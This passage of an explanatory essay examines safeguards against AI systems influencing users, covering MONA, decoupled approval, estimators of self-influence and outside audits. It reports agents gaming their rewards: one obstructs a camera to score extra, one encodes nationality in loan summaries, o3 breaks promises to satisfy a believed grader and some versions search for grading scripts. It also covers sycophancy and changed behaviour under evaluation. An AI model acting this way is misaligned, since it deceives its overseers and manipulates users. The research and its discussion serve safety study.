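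The third setting was a simple grid where an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both blocks in for extra reward. The agent that optimized one step at a time, with approval based on the intended behaviour, pushed in a single block. When the approval was noisier, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task at all, but it cheated again if it looked too far ahead. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon let it complete the task without cheating.

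These results are encouraging about multi-step incentives, but all three settings are far simpler than a live platform. The language model experiments had only two steps each. Nobody's beliefs or tastes changed in any of them.

### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can learn only strategies whose steps look good to its overseer. The researchers give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer probably would not have approved it, so it would have been hard to learn with MONA.

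In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. But where the reward is faulty, a strategy that nobody understands may be a discovery or a way of cheating, and the overseer can't tell which. The researchers therefore see MONA as giving up some performance for more confidence about consequences. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss them.

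MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot could win a good rating with one harmful reply, so MONA would not have removed its incentive to give one. The MONA paper recommends making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but concedes that this may be very restrictive for highly capable systems.

### How a good estimate can undo the overseer's work

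An overseer of a recommender would want help foreseeing how readers will change, but how the overseer uses that help is critical. Suppose the overseer of the polarizing recommender consults an accurate user model and sets the approval score equal to the later clicks the model predicts. With seven right-wing articles shown and fifteen left-wing ones to come, polarization would produce 5.25 extra clicks, or 0.75 for each right-wing article. That outweighs the 0.3 clicks lost by showing each one. The recommender would learn to polarize its users even though it optimizes only one step at a time, because the approval score already includes the predicted later clicks.

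This problem appeared in the MONA loan experiment when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a score for the decision a frozen model made on the rewritten application. The agent could no longer coordinate with a future version of itself, but it learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model, and nationality again affected who got a loan.

They therefore rank sources of approval partly by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer considers how they would finish the task themselves and whether the action would help. This is also the most restrictive, because the overseer has to be able to complete the plan. In a less restrictive version, the overseer only has to see why the action would be useful if the agent carried on. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, falls in the middle. The market's traders might notice the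 nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, without telling the overseer that the reward comes from cheating. At the unsafe end, the overseer lets the agent play out the whole task in a simulator and passes on the resulting reward. A perfect simulator would give the agent much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning.

This strongly supports premise 2, since here a more accurate estimate can make the safeguard worse. To benefit from a user model, the overseer has to judge whether the predicted changes in people are acceptable, instead of passing on the reward those changes would bring. That takes human attention, and an overseer who scores millions of recommendations will want to automate it.

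### Decoupled approval

Decoupled approval (Uesato et al., 2020) addresses a narrower problem, where an action corrupts its own feedback. The agent takes one action and asks for feedback on another, sampled independently from the same policy.

Suppose a chatbot gives a flattering reply half the time. A user who hasn't been flattered would rate the plain reply 6 and the flattering one 5. Flattery puts the user in a good mood, which adds 2 points to the next rating they give. If they rate the reply they received, the flattering one gets 7 and the plain one gets 6. Under decoupled approval, they rate a separately sampled draft instead. Whichever draft they rate, they have a 50% chance of being in a good mood, which adds 1 point on average. The plain draft averages 7 and the flattering one 6, so training favours plain replies.

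The method doesn't require an estimate of how much flattery raises ratings, but it assumes that the good mood raises every draft's rating equally. If flattery made people like flattery more, and added 4 points only to flattering drafts, those drafts would average 7 and the plain ones 6. To rule this out, a designer would need to study how users respond.

### What a general-purpose model already knows

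Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender began with no knowledge of people, but a language model learns a great deal about flattery, addiction and persuasion from its training text, and may also learn how developers train and score models like it. Keeping a separate estimator secret can't remove this knowledge. It is difficult to determine whether models use it unprompted.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this with beliefs about a model's grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership prefers,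 not how any model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

The researchers ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The late version therefore responded much more to what it believed the grader rewarded. On 14 coding tests with harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, models also followed the grader's preference more often as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others.

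This matters for a frozen estimator because the estimator is a grader. A model that aims to satisfy its grader would try to keep its *estimated* influence low, and if it had worked out which kinds of influence the estimator misses, it might use those on people. Hiding the formula would help only if the model couldn't guess it. Højmark and colleagues planted the beliefs themselves, so the contrast between their copies doesn't show that a model could form accurate beliefs unaided. But versions from the same run searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of samples on some tests, which suggests that at least some models look for the information.

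The study did not test beliefs about how human users change, which are probably harder to get right than beliefs about a grader. The result may also not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason to think that the tendency depends on how developers train a model. Højmark and colleagues' results for another model, gpt-oss-120b, fit that view. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for versions that others had trained to cheat on tests.

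### Why reward-seeking might spread

Nobody set out to teach o3 to care about its grader. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a simple account of how unrewarded traits can spread. Let $s$ be 1 for outputs that show a trait and 0 for others, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step changes the probability of an output. The change in how common the trait is equals

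$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are deferential, and a training step makes those replies 10% more likely and the rest 10% less likely. The deferential share then rises to 55%, whether the reward was for deference or for something that usually accompanied it. A trait that appears in none of the outputs can't spread this way.

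Soubki and colleagues tested the account on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Withholding every fact about users' reactions from this model would therefore not have prevented it from becoming sycophantic.

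Reward-seeking could spread in a similar way, since a model that works out what its grader rewards will often score well. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Attention to the grader is useful in every environment, unlike cheating that relies on a quirk of one. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can likewise make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare before training.

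A designer might train a policy against many estimators of self-influence so that it can't exploit the errors of any one. But if the prediction is right, this could also make the policy better at working out what an estimator rewards. Reserving some estimators for a final test avoids the extra training pressure, though a model that recognizes the test may still behave differently during it. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

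### The firm that holds the estimate

None of these arrangements stops a firm from using its own estimate. Even if a designer gives the policy only a penalty, the firm still has the user model. Setting two weights to zero turned Carroll and colleagues' penalized objective into an exploitative one. Google used its estimate of ads blindness to choose its ads, and users benefited. Whether users benefit in other cases depends on the firm's incentives and on what others can make it do.

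The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. They must also do this before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to elections, public debate and people's mental well-being, and the assessment must consider how recommender systems contribute to them. In effect, the law requires large platforms to produce at least a rough self-influence estimate. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit, and their compliance staff must be independent of the teams that run the service. But these provisions don't stop a product team from using the same measurements to increase engagement.

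The Act also lets approved researchers request platform data to study systemic risks. This could give outsiders part of what they need to build their own estimate, although a platform can ask to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Data access doesn't let researchers run experiments on the platform, and logs alone often can't separate a system's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' browser extension overcame this limitation without Google's help. An auditor who measures live users in this way also avoids the problem of a model recognizing a test, but people have already experienced the influence by the time anyone measures it.

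An auditor usually needs a firm's cooperation to find problems before deployment, and a public dispute in December 2026 shows how uncertain that cooperation can be. OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, check whether its models might secretly work against their developers' intentions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's research chief, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was not providing the promised access and had narrowed the evaluation to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer. Chen said the evaluators had the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

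Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to judge who is right. But the terms of the arrangement leave OpenAI a lot of control. It can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it can redact confidential material from Apollo's final report. Nightingale, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

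That audit concerns deception rather than influence on users, but an auditor of influence would need similar access. Besides the saved policy and its penalty scores, the auditor would have to see how many versions the firm had tried, what it had selected them for, and whether anyone had used the user model for anything other than the penalty.
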